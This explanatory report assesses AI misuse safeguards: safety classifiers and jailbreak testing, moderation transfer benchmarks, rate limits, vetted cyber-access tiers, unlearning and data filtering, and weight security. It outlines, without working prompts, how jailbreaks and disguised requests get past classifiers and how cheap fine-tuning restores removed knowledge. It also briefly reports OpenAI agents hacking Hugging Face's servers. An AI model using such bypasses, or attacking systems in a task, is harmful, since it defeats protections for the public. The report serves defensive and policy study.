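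The final design's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% for the older design in the 2026 comparison. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop, using the 0.38% from the 2025 paper as the baseline. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The live-traffic figures also count correct refusals, so the true false-positive rates must be somewhat lower.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness. At the older design's rate, the same number of attempts would have exposed about four, so luck could explain part of the difference. The classifiers also protected different Claude models in different rounds. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without a probe, although it took a lot of effort and automated tools.

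### What OpenAI and the UK institute report

OpenAI's published results for Astra give little information about its classifiers. In tests of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures reflect better training of the model itself. OpenAI states in the system card that it ran its jailbreak tests without the safeguards it uses in the live product, and that classifiers make a successful attack much harder. The claim about classifiers is plausible, but anyone judging the product also needs results with them switched on.

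The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models, has attacked complete systems from several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, states that staff found weaknesses in every system they tested, though some had become much harder to break. Jailbreaking one model for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

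The protection is also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, reports that the same model took about five hours to unlock for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that robustness mostly depends on how much effort and money a company has put into its defences. More capable models therefore don't necessarily have better safeguards, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes. A buyer can't assume that a strong result for biology applies to fraud or harassment.

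Hours of expert effort may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can find jailbreaks, providers depend more on detecting the attempts and closing the accounts responsible.

### What ModerationBench shows about transfer

Companies now offer the same classifiers for chatbots and social media posts, so it matters whether a classifier trained for one job can do the other. Majumdar and colleagues tested this with ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts with text and often images. They chose 1,000 posts at random, 1,000 that Bluesky had labelled, 1,000 that resembled labelled posts but had no label, and 1,000 from verified organisations. Two researchers judged each post against Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements.

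These are the results for the random posts. Except for Llama Guard in its standard form, the models received Bluesky's policy as instructions.

| System | Unsafe posts caught | Flags that were correct | Wrong flags per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's deployed system | 12% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 55% | 0.8 |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | 67% | 42% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 31% | 2.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83% | 30% | 2.3 |
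| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 50% | 16% | 5 |
| Llama Guard 4, its own policy | 42% | 9% | 10 |

Every post that Bluesky's system flagged here was unsafe, but it missed most of the unsafe posts, as a system with a very high threshold would. Gemini 3.5 caught far more, but nearly half of its flags were wrong. The F1 score, which combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of unsafe posts caught, was 0.22 for Bluesky and 0.60 for Gemini on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 ignores how harmful each kind of mistake is, so the higher score doesn't necessarily make Gemini the better choice. A platform that deletes whatever its software flags may prefer Bluesky's setting, while one that sends flags to human reviewers would probably prefer Gemini's.

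Llama Guard 4 is a safety model that Meta made by further training Llama 4 Scout to recognise unsafe prompts and AI answers. It did worse than Scout on all four groups of posts. With its own policy, it flagged about 15% of the harmless posts from verified organisations, compared with 2% for Scout. Giving it Bluesky's policy helped but didn't close the gap. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed list of harms made the model hard to steer towards a different list.

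That explanation is probably incomplete, because Shieldstral, a safety model designed to accept any policy, also scored below the general model it was compared with. It caught 96% of the unsafe random posts, but only by flagging a third of all posts. Social media posts may be too different from the prompts and AI answers that safety models are trained on.

The random sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts, and Bluesky's 12% amounts to roughly three of them, so small differences in the table mean little. Llama Guard's poor result is more reliable because it recurs among the posts that Bluesky had already labelled. Llama Guard caught 53% of the unsafe posts in that group using its own policy, while Scout caught 96%. Researchers, not professional moderators, judged the posts, and some apparent misses may reflect a different reading of the policy.

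ModerationBench tests transfer in only one direction, because nobody ran Bluesky's system on requests to a chatbot. The base-rate formula suggests that transfer in the other direction could work badly. Gemini's results imply that it wrongly flagged between 1% and 2% of harmless posts. If only one item in 100,000 were harmful, a classifier with those error rates would block about 2,000 harmless items for every harmful one it caught.

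Detailed rules seem to help in both settings. When Majumdar and colleagues added the exact scope of each label and its exceptions, the general models flagged about half as many posts and their F1 scores rose by up to 25%. Sharma and colleagues found that listing permitted topics was essential to avoid blocking too much. A company that adopts someone else's classifier should therefore write out its own exceptions and test the classifier on a sample of its own traffic.

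### Where the two jobs differ

Speed need not be a major obstacle for platforms. Gemma 4 classified about 49 posts a minute with the full policy. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over ten months, or about 2,600 a minute, so about 53 copies of their setup could handle the average volume. If a queue builds up at a busy time, a harmful post gets views for a few extra minutes. Delay is a bigger problem for a chatbot, because its answer either pauses while the classifier catches up or reaches the user unchecked.

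Platforms and developers also have different context available. ModerationBench treats each post separately, although a reply may be rude or friendly depending on the thread, and a harmless-looking post may link to something worse. A platform can look at the thread, the account's history and complaints from other users. A developer's classifier can read the whole conversation, but usually only the person who asked sees the answer, and someone who wanted a dangerous answer won't report it. That person can also spread the questions over several conversations. OpenAI says its safeguards have become better at connecting them.

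Attackers have more freedom to disguise content in a chat than in a post, because only they have to understand the chatbot's answer, while a post has to make sense to an audience. They can also try again within seconds if an attempt fails. But an attacker who gets past the classifier with a disguised request may receive worse instructions. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods of disguising requests on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Some future method could do less damage to the answers.

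Finally, a platform can stop the harm from a missed post by removing it, but a developer can't take back an answer. One answer is rarely enough to make a weapon, though, and Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show why. If a process has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting full details for each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They treat the steps as independent and equally difficult, which real ones are not. A trained chemist could also fill in several missing steps without help, so the classifier protects least against people who are already closest to succeeding.

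## Slow users down or restrict who gets access

Classifiers judge what a post or request contains. A service can also limit how much each person can do at once, or who can do it at all, whatever the content. WhatsApp, Meta's private messaging app, has limited how much users can do at once on a huge scale since 2018. AI companies rely more on restricting who gets access, especially for models that are good at hacking.

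### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp tightened its limits in three steps:

- In July 2018 it began a test that let users forward a message to at most 20 chats at a time, or five in India. Rumours had contributed to about a dozen deaths in mob violence there since May, as Poynter (2018) reported.
- In January 2019 it extended the limit of five to everyone, after what Nieman Lab quotes the company as calling a six-month evaluation.
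- In April 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, it limited "highly forwarded" messages to one chat at a time. A message falls into this group once people have shared it at least five times, according to Digital Trends.

WhatsApp's forwarding limits slow people down without stopping them, because someone who wants to reach more chats can forward the message again. The limits also don't require WhatsApp to read messages, which it encrypts end to end.

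WhatsApp says total forwards fell by 25% worldwide after the earlier limits. About two weeks after the third change, it reported a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020). Both are the company's own before-and-after comparisons, with no control group. Forwarding had also risen sharply in the weeks before April 2020, so part of the 70% fall might have happened anyway. Neither figure measures how many falsehoods the limits stopped, because people forward jokes and prayers as well as rumours.

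### Why a limit on a few people can cut total reach

A simple model called a branching process shows how such a limit works. Suppose each person who receives a message causes R further shares on average, and each share reaches one new person. The first recipient leads to R more, who lead to R² more, and so on:

Total reach = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R), if R is below 1

Each original message reaches 10 people when R is 0.9 and 2.5 when R is 0.6. This one-third cut in R reduces the total by three-quarters because preventing a share also prevents the shares that would have followed it.

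A forwarding limit may directly affect very few people. Suppose that out of 100 recipients, 60 don't forward the message, 35 send it to one chat and five send it to 11 chats each. That makes 90 forwards, so R is 0.9. A limit of five chats would directly affect only the last five people, assuming they don't forward the message a second time.

| Limit | Forwards per 100 recipients | R | Total reach | R if every chat has ten readers |
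|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| Five chats | 60 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 6 |
| One chat | 40 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 4 |

The main weakness, shown in the last column, is that WhatsApp's limit counts chats, and a chat can be a group, which in 2019 could have up to 256 members. When R is above 1, each round of forwarding is larger than the one before, and the message spreads until there are no new people to reach or people lose interest. If R stays above 1, lowering it mostly delays the spread. With R at 3, the 13th round is the first to reach more than a million people. Halving R to 1.5 delays that to the 35th round.

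In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion with real data. They joined public WhatsApp groups devoted to politics in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and tracked 784,000 different images around each country's election. They built a network from 6,470 groups, linking any two that shared a member, and simulated a rumour spreading through it like an infection. Users who received the rumour had a set chance of passing it on, to at most five, 20 or 256 groups.

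The lower limits slowed the rumour tenfold according to the paper's results section, and up to a hundredfold according to its conclusion. They didn't stop a highly viral one. The basic simulation makes that outcome likely because its users never lose interest, so Melo and colleagues also gave the rumour a limited life. With the five-group limit in place, a rumour that circulated for 100 steps still reached more than half the users, and one that circulated for 150 steps reached nearly all of them. At around 50 steps, many users had seen the rumour but not yet shared it, so WhatsApp could still have switched off forwarding for that item.

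The time this leaves for fact-checkers varies a lot. When the researchers used the real gaps between posts, the rumour reached 60% of the Indian users within 200 minutes, but took over two weeks to reach 80% of the Indonesian users. A fact-checker might respond within two weeks, but usually not within 200 minutes. The study covers only public groups and predates the one-chat limit. That limit is closer to the study's recommendation of temporary restrictions on suspect users and content.

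### Prompts to read or reconsider

A prompt briefly delays users but leaves the decision to them. In September 2020, Twitter said that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing its prompt to read before retweeting, and that some then decided not to retweet. It didn't say how many people did so, or whether the articles they decided not to share were false.

There is better evidence on a second prompt, which asked people to reconsider a reply that Twitter's software had flagged as offensive. In a randomised experiment published in 2022, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico found that users who got the prompt posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than a control group. Prompted users cancelled 9% of the flagged tweets, revised 22% and posted the rest unchanged.

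Small effects can still matter when an item is close to spreading on its own. If a prompt deters one sharer in ten, R falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and total reach falls by almost half, from 10 to 5.3. If R starts at 0.4, the same prompt reduces total reach by only about 6%.

AI companies have added a comparable pause for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI encourages its security customers to run its coding agent, Codex, in a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. This protects careful customers from the model's mistakes but does little against malicious ones, who can leave the mode off.

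### When rate limits and spending caps help

For a model, the closest counterpart to a forwarding limit is a rate limit, which caps how many requests an account can make in a given time. A spending cap has much the same effect because it limits the account's bill. Both work best when the harm grows with the number of outputs.

A fraudster who has a model write 50,000 personalised e-mails a day would earn $5,000 a day if one e-mail in 5,000 found a victim and each victim lost $500. A daily limit of 2,000 e-mails per account would cut this to $200, but the fraudster could get back to $5,000 by opening 25 accounts, which would cost only $125 at $5 each. The limit therefore achieves little unless accounts are hard to get. If identity checks or quick closure of accounts used for fraud raised the cost of using an account for a day above $200, the fraudster would lose money. The limit also works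 only if the fraudster needs the model to write each e-mail, since anyone can send one generic message 50,000 times without using the model again.

Rate limits offer almost no protection when a few good answers are enough to cause harm. A person who needs 200 answers about making a toxin can collect them over a week without asking more questions than a keen chemistry student would. Lowering the limit far enough to stop this would make the product useless to nearly everyone else.

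Hacking falls somewhere between the two. Searching a large body of software for flaws takes a lot of computing. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching the Linux kernel for flaws and found 948, or about $1,270 per flaw. But a single attack can be cheap. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in a test by Anthropic, a small Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack for $20.40 and 20 minutes of human attention. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so the prices aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a monthly cap of $1,000 would hinder a defender, who needs to find most of the flaws in a system, more than an attacker, who needs only one.

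A rate limit still helps against an agent that attacks thousands of targets automatically, because it gives the provider more time to notice the attack. As with WhatsApp, the delay helps only if someone uses the extra time to act.

### How the vetted-user programmes work

Because volume limits are weak in these cases, developers have started restricting who gets the capability. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The scheme is now part of OpenAI's security product range, Daybreak, which has had two access tiers since August.

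Anthropic started with a much narrower release. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability had caused alarm, to about 50 partners so that they could search their own software for flaws. It expanded this scheme, Project Glasswing, in June, according to Davison (2026) in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had let vetted security teams use other Claude models with fewer blocks. Mythos Preview was still not on general release in November, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. But all three tiers of the merged programme include Mythos 5.1, a later model from the same family, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

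| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models, but normally not on GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red members with separate approval | A version of Astra trained to find and exploit flaws |
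| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams, small security firms, open-source maintainers and researchers who have reported flaws before | Incident response, malware analysis and checking of flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | A few organisations, vetted with the US government | Tests of high-risk systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

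OpenAI says individuals who want Daybreak Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and must live in a region the programme covers. Organisations must describe their security work and what they want the model for. OpenAI also considers whether an applicant could strengthen the wider security community. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within a few days but may take weeks to answer those for Red Team Access, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

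Both companies have measured what their access tiers allow. OpenAI tested how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber, available under Daybreak Red, completed 95%. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten multistage hacking challenges. For ordinary users, its safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

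In both programmes, the first tier unlocks very little offensive work, and nearly all of the increase comes at the tier open only to organisations. The tests don't show how well the lower tiers serve everyday defence, because almost all of the tasks are ones those tiers aren't meant for. Auditors should look hardest at the checks between the first and second tiers, because a wrong approval there unlocks the most offensive work.

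### What identity checks can and can't do

A forwarding limit slightly inconveniences every user, while an access tier gives some people everything they asked for and others nothing. That makes an access tier less like friction and more like account verification, where platforms check people's identities before awarding a badge. The EU's fine over X's misleading paid checkmarks, mentioned earlier, shows that a badge is of little use when anyone can buy it.

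A careful check can establish who an applicant is, but what they plan to do is much harder to verify. Suppose 10,000 defenders and 100 criminals apply to a programme that admits 95% of the defenders and 5% of the criminals. It lets in 9,500 defenders and five criminals, and turns away 500 defenders. If criminals then take over one in 500 of the admitted defenders' accounts, 19 more criminals get in, nearly four times as many as passed the checks.

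OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that its vetting measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside other safeguards. But vetting makes misuse easier to trace, which should discourage people who would have to use their own name.

Providers need different defences against multiple accounts and stolen credentials. If every account requires an identity check, someone who opens 25 accounts to escape a rate limit has to pass 25 checks. A provider can also look for accounts that share a document, payment card or device. Both measures work less well against a criminal who buys accounts that other people have verified.

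OpenAI guards against theft by requiring individual members to sign in with a passkey that stays on a physical device and can't be copied. Members who don't comply go back to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Companies that connect their own software use an API key, a string of text that is easy to copy, so OpenAI accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on an approved list. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant sign-in for its Red Team tier, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. These measures don't stop a dishonest employee of an approved firm.

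Providers look for such people by monitoring use, but that creates a problem for security firms with confidential client data. Anthropic generally has to retain the data of members of its programme to check for misuse. The company has promised eligible firms a system that keeps the data in cloud storage they control. Until that system is available, organisations already approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without data retention can keep that arrangement in the programme.

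### Complaints about access

Many defenders say that models refuse too much of their work, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported when OpenAI introduced the Daybreak tiers. After OpenAI's own agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models because Claude's safeguards wrongly flagged its investigation as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A company can't wait several days for approval during a break-in, so security teams should apply for access before they need it.

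Some complaints concern the checks themselves. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher says they passed the identity check but were still rejected. Anthropic had verified the same person at once, and OpenAI's support staff said they couldn't escalate the case. One post can't show how common this is, but OpenAI confirms that its support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. It also admits that a fault in its process led it to remove some individuals from Daybreak Blue. It apologised and invited them to reapply, without guaranteeing that they would regain access.

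At the same time, the lowest tier may be too easy to join. Max Justicz, a robotics entrepreneur who looks for software flaws as a hobby, told Fernholz that he got into Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He then used GPT-5.6 Sol to find, in two hours, a severe flaw affecting Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. He reported the flaw, but a less scrupulous hobbyist could have kept it secret. Justicz also complained that OpenAI had since weakened the tier. His complaint fits the current rules, under which Blue members normally get the standard safeguards on the newest Astra models.

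Large organisations have the best access. Neither company lets individuals apply for the tiers that allow simulated attacks. An independent researcher with a record of reporting flaws can join Anthropic's first tier, but newcomers have to build that record without the tools their competitors use. A small firm may also lack the staff to complete a security review.

OpenAI's main answer is to reach smaller organisations through their suppliers. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme that builds its models into existing security products and services. Axios lists IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the participants. A small hospital could benefit without applying for access, although it would have to buy the product. The programme does much less for independent researchers, who want to direct the search themselves. A provider could help them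 by offering supervised sessions on its own equipment, or by letting universities and open-source foundations vouch for them.

### What the head start has achieved

Restricted release is supposed to let defenders fix their software before attackers get similar tools. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found about 5,500 more in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these were critical or high severity. The partners' figure comes from only 33 organisations, according to Punto Informatico, and Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher.

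Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 patches released so far, equal to about 7% of the known flaws, though one patch may fix several. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that experts consider repair the bottleneck. There is also no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these flaws the partners would have found with ordinary models. OpenAI's most striking results, such as finding 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, came from its own researchers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). These results are therefore weak evidence about the value of vetting outsiders.

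Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models...*, argues that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. He writes that open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and that attackers prefer them because no company monitors their use. He would make hacking capabilities widely available in hosted models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He expects defenders to gain more from this because they outnumber attackers and control the software under attack.

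His estimate of the gap has held up fairly well. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. This is one benchmark, and the newest restricted models may be well ahead of both.

Saxe's conclusion is less certain than his estimate. A four-month head start is useful to a company that can repair its software in that time, and general release in April would have given attackers the same tool on the first day. But a hospital or water company that takes a year to install updates gains little from the head start, no matter who finds the flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI should therefore publish how many serious flaws their members have fixed and how long the repairs took, alongside the number found.

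## Remove the capability, protect the weights or withhold release

Vetting users leaves the full capability on the developer's servers, where a criminal with a stolen account can still use it. A developer can go further by removing dangerous knowledge from the model, protecting the file that holds the weights, or not releasing the model at all. Platforms have little experience with these measures. Facebook, for example, can delete a post that explains how to make a toxin, but it has never controlled whether the author knew how to make one.

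### Suppress knowledge after training

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it can no longer use part of what it learned. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measures this with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the benchmark (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) covers knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge or is closely related to it, such as published research on making viruses more transmissible. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to help because it can't combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

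Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, which later papers call RMU. It trains the finished model further on hazardous and harmless text. The training pushes the model's internal signals for hazardous text towards a random direction, so that the later stages of the calculation receive noise, and keeps the signals for harmless text close to those of the original model. The method reduced WMDP scores significantly and mostly preserved general ability. Li and colleagues reported that adversarial prompts didn't bring the knowledge back.

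Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a smaller collection of text, is a much harder test, and anyone with the weights can do it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used RMU to suppress medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and then fine-tuned the model on medical papers. The model's performance on medical text began to recover almost immediately. Apparently the knowledge had stayed in the weights and RMU had only blocked access to it.

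Much of the continuing research on unlearning uses small, old models. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still tests on Zephyr, a model with seven billion parameters. The WMDP benchmark also varies, since *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists only about 3,670 questions. An auditor who receives a WMDP score should ask which version produced it.

### Keep the knowledge out of the training data

The alternative is to filter the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The work came from the non-profit EleutherAI and AISI, and the filter had three steps:

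1. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology, which gave a list of 6,178 terms.
2. Software flagged every training document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the main collection.
3. A strict filter discarded everything flagged. A milder one first had a classifier read the flagged documents and put back those it judged harmless.

Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, even in the version that used the most computing. O'Brien and colleagues trained in two stages, a long one on web pages and a short one with more scientific text, and tried the filters in every combination. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly.

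| Filter in first stage, second stage | Hazardous biology, options side by side | Hazardous biology, options scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict, strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Strict, mild | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Mild, mild | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Mild, strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

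Filtering removed between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the options were shown side by side, and nearly all of it when they were scored separately. Separate scoring is probably the better measure, because a model that sees the options together can sometimes pick the right one without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped 405 questions from the side-by-side test because three other models could answer them from the options alone.

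General knowledge scores fell by less than two percentage points. But these models did poorly even without a filter, so the results are weak evidence of how much performance a leading model would lose from filtering.

Filtering whole documents also wastes harmless text, because a single hazardous sentence can cause an entire article to be removed. An earlier study by Anthropic filtered out whole documents about weapons. Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford tested removing single tokens instead. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping biology. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was one-thirtieth, a much smaller effect. Knowledge of biology fell slightly,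 and other subjects were unaffected.

Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the leading models are far larger than those tested. But a filtered model can still produce fluent nonsense, and one told a user that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. A provider should therefore also train the model to refuse questions about the subject that was filtered out. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made this easier: after the same refusal training, a token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, with no noticeable increase in refusals on other subjects.

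Filtering training data can weaken a model's capability much more for some viruses than for others, and an average can hide the difference. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and someone could misuse them to design a pathogen. In the largest model, which has three billion parameters, predictions about mutations in viral proteins became clearly worse, while those about other proteins stayed as good as before. For viral proteins, the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements fell by 0.124 on average, but most of that drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell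 by only 0.018. Anyone who relies on such a filter should ask for results on the particular agents that worry them.

### Work out what it costs to undo

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtering held up more than ten times as long as the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not weaken the filtering, but it made the post-training methods fail, so a company could remove such a safeguard by accident.

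Maiwald and colleagues are less impressed by the same result. They calculate that a full fine-tuning run of this kind costs about $50 in rented computing, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. Restoring their own largest protein model cost $47 to $79.

But computing is only part of the cost. O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle may be obtaining suitable text, and note that producing the WMDP questions and their accompanying documents cost over $200,000. Maiwald and colleagues accept that their estimate assumes the attacker already has the data. The two positions are compatible. Filtering is a weak barrier for protein models, because anyone can download the missing sequences from public databases, but it is a stronger one for knowledge that few people have written down. Even then, one capable person could restore the knowledge and publish the result for everyone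 else.

### Check what a search can put back

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models did well when given the abstract with each question. A user can get the same effect by pasting a paper into the prompt, and a model that searches the web may find the paper on its own.

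A second safeguard, circuit breaking, trains the finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal signals. This stopped the model from using the abstract, but nothing O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

When a filtered model finds a paper through search, it adds little for an expert, who could read the paper without it. It adds more for a novice, who may need the model to explain the paper or work out why an experiment failed. A provider should therefore test a filtered model with its search tool switched on, since a test without it may make the product look safer than it is.

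O'Brien and colleagues suggest a more useful arrangement for hosted models, in which the provider filters the model for everyone and connects it to a database of the missing knowledge only for trusted users. A trusted virologist would then get help that an anonymous user wouldn't, and the provider could change who has access without retraining the model.

### Skills are harder to remove than facts

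Hacking knowledge is a poor target for removal because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require recognising it first. Li and colleagues mostly chose questions about attack for their cybersecurity section, but still warned that unlearning this knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers.

Removing a few documents also wouldn't remove a model's skill at finding flaws. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a few sources, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Skill at finding flaws doesn't quite fit any of these categories, but a model probably builds it from a large amount of ordinary code. A filter strict enough to remove it would also make the model a bad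 programmer.

One alternative is to confine the hazardous ability to a small part of the weights during training. Maiwald and colleagues explain that the developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep the complete model for trusted users. Researchers have demonstrated this on small models, but large developers currently restrict access to hacking capabilities by vetting people instead.

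### Protect the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguard classifiers, rate limits, identity checks and account bans, because these run on the developer's servers. The effects of refusal training are stored in the weights, but a thief can usually undo them cheaply by fine-tuning. Platforms face no equivalent loss, because a thief who copied Facebook's ranking software wouldn't get its users, and Facebook could go on demoting posts as before.

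The earlier bioweapon example shows how theft limits the value of other safeguards. The model added 1,000 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 250 with them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone steals the weights at the start of the year and publishes them. Expected deaths are then 0.9 × 250 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 325. If the developer improves its safeguards enough to cut expected deaths from the hosted model from 250 to 25, the total falls to about 123, and theft accounts for 100 of them. Halving the chance of theft would then prevent about 49 deaths a year, while perfect safeguards on the hosted model would prevent about 23.

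Most discussion of this risk uses a scale from the research organisation RAND. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and dishonest insiders |
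| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those same states |

Laboratories' levels on this scale aren't public, according to *Security*, a talk about data centres and weights published by the research group FAR.AI. The talk adds that researchers' own laptops sometimes still hold copies of weights, although the speaker expects laboratories to confine them increasingly to data centres. Companies also use their own scales. Anthropic activated its "Safety Level 3" protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but that doesn't mean the company had reached RAND's SL3.

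The highest security level is still partly a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first published in May 2026, sets out requirements for data centres that could plausibly defeat a top-priority state attack. The requirements are also meant to keep researchers productive, which is difficult because every extra barrier around the weights slows the people who work with them. A customer or regulator should ask a laboratory which attackers it has designed its defences to stop, who has tested them, and whether they protect every copy of the weights.

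Protecting a model's weights doesn't protect the knowledge of how to train another model like it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on an important training technique in a short conversation. A rival with enough computing power could then build a similar model without stealing any weights.

### Withhold the release

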